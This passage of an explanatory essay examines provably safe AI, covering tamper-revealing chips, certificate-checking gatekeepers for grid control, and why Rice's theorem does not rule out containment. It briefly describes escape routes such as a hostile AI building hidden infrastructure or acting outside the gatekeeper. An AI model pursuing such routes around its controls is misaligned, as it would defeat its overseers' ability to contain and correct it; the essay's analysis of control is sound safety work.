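The large software proofs of 2026 show that AI support for proof arrived sooner than that. But Dickson's distinction between proof and modelling has held up better. AI-written models of databases often fail to match the real software, even though a database is much easier to observe than a society.

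### Matching the certificate to the machine

Even if the model and the specification are both right, a certificate describes a design, and Dickson asks how anyone could know that a particular machine matches it. The machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and users of a chatbot on a remote server can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require intensive, continuous physical inspection.

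Dalrymple and colleagues, drawing on Tegmark and Omohundro, propose hardware that reveals tampering. A chip could hold a secret key and use it to sign a digital fingerprint of the program it is running. The grid operator would compare that fingerprint with the one in the certificate. If someone opened the chip, it would erase the key and could no longer sign anything.

This would detect a substituted program, but not a flaw that the manufacturer built into the chip. It also would not show that a transformer can carry the load that the world model assumes. Ammann lists the general problem of showing that a proof is about the system in question, rather than another one, as needing further research.

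### Gatekeepers

Many of these difficulties shrink if the AI can act only through a gatekeeper. In the grid, the AI might propose a schedule every few minutes, together with a certificate. A small trusted program checks the certificate and sends the commands only if it is valid. Otherwise a verified backup controller takes over, because operators cannot simply switch off the grid. A runtime monitor also hands control to the backup if readings contradict the world model.

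The proposal is a shield with a larger world model, so the guarantee holds even for a dishonest AI, as long as every command goes through the gatekeeper and the world model is correct.

The guarantee does not cover anything the AI does by another route. One commenter on Dickson's post argued that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem and said his long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure.

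The commenters also give an example from ordinary software. A programmer can prove that a program never overflows its own memory, but it is much harder to prove that the program's harmless-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, because the world model would have to include that database and its bug. A gatekeeper can avoid the problem by blocking the AI's access to other systems, but this makes the AI less useful.

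Companies may also refuse to use gatekeepers. Hatfield-Dodds argues that replacing generally capable AI with verified tools would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost to fall once developers can reuse specifications and methods. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, wants the law to ban AGI that has no quantitative safety limits, much as countries ban the sale of untested drugs. A grid operator can require a gatekeeper for its own grid without such a law, but requiring one for all advanced AI would take the international agreement that Ammann now thinks less likely.

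### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics make the much stronger claim that proving advanced AI safe is impossible in principle. They often appeal to results about the limits of computation.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

For example, suppose someone claims to have a perfect detector for programs that ever send the command "open every switch on the grid". For any program Q, they could write a new program that runs Q with its outputs blocked and then sends the command. The new program sends the command only if Q finishes, so the detector could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

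The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program. Engineers can still write a particular program and prove something about it, as the one-line proof for the stopping robot shows. Omohundro makes this point about Turing's result, arguing that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software because engineers can design systems they can verify.

A gatekeeper doesn't need a perfect detector of unsafe programs, because it can reject any program that arrives without a valid proof of safety, including some that are safe. Checking a proof always finishes, since a proof is a finite list of steps.

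The gatekeeper will never be able to prove some safe programs safe. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the gatekeeper's own system of logic and opens every switch if it finds one. This program is safe if the logic is consistent. But by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the program safe, though a grid operator loses nothing by rejecting this particular program.

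*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, is the clearest published case of confusing the two claims. They show that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether running it would harm people. That result is correct, but the title does not follow from it, because blocking every program that a checker cannot prove harmless is enough to contain an AI.

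*On Controllability of AI* (2020) similarly claims that even if someone could build a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. If the claim covers every safe system, small verified programs are counterexamples, at least relative to their models. If it means only that no general procedure can prove safety, it does not rule out a proof for a system that engineers designed to be verified.

The paper also quotes practical doubts that don't depend on this confusion. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suspects that a provably safe AGI would need an infeasible amount of computing power, and warns that a proof could become irrelevant if physicists revise their theories. Another passage expresses the intuition that nobody will be able to prove anything significant about extremely complex systems. That fairly describes the situation in 2026 for a language model with a trillion parameters, which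 is why Dalrymple and colleagues would have a verifier check an AI's outputs instead of its internal workings.

The paper also quotes a claim that hard guarantees are impossible for adaptive systems in unpredictable, unknown environments. Adaptation alone does not rule out such guarantees, because a shield's guarantee holds for any policy the agent learns. An unknown environment is a real obstacle because it puts the accuracy of the world model in doubt, but this problem is unrelated to Rice's theorem.
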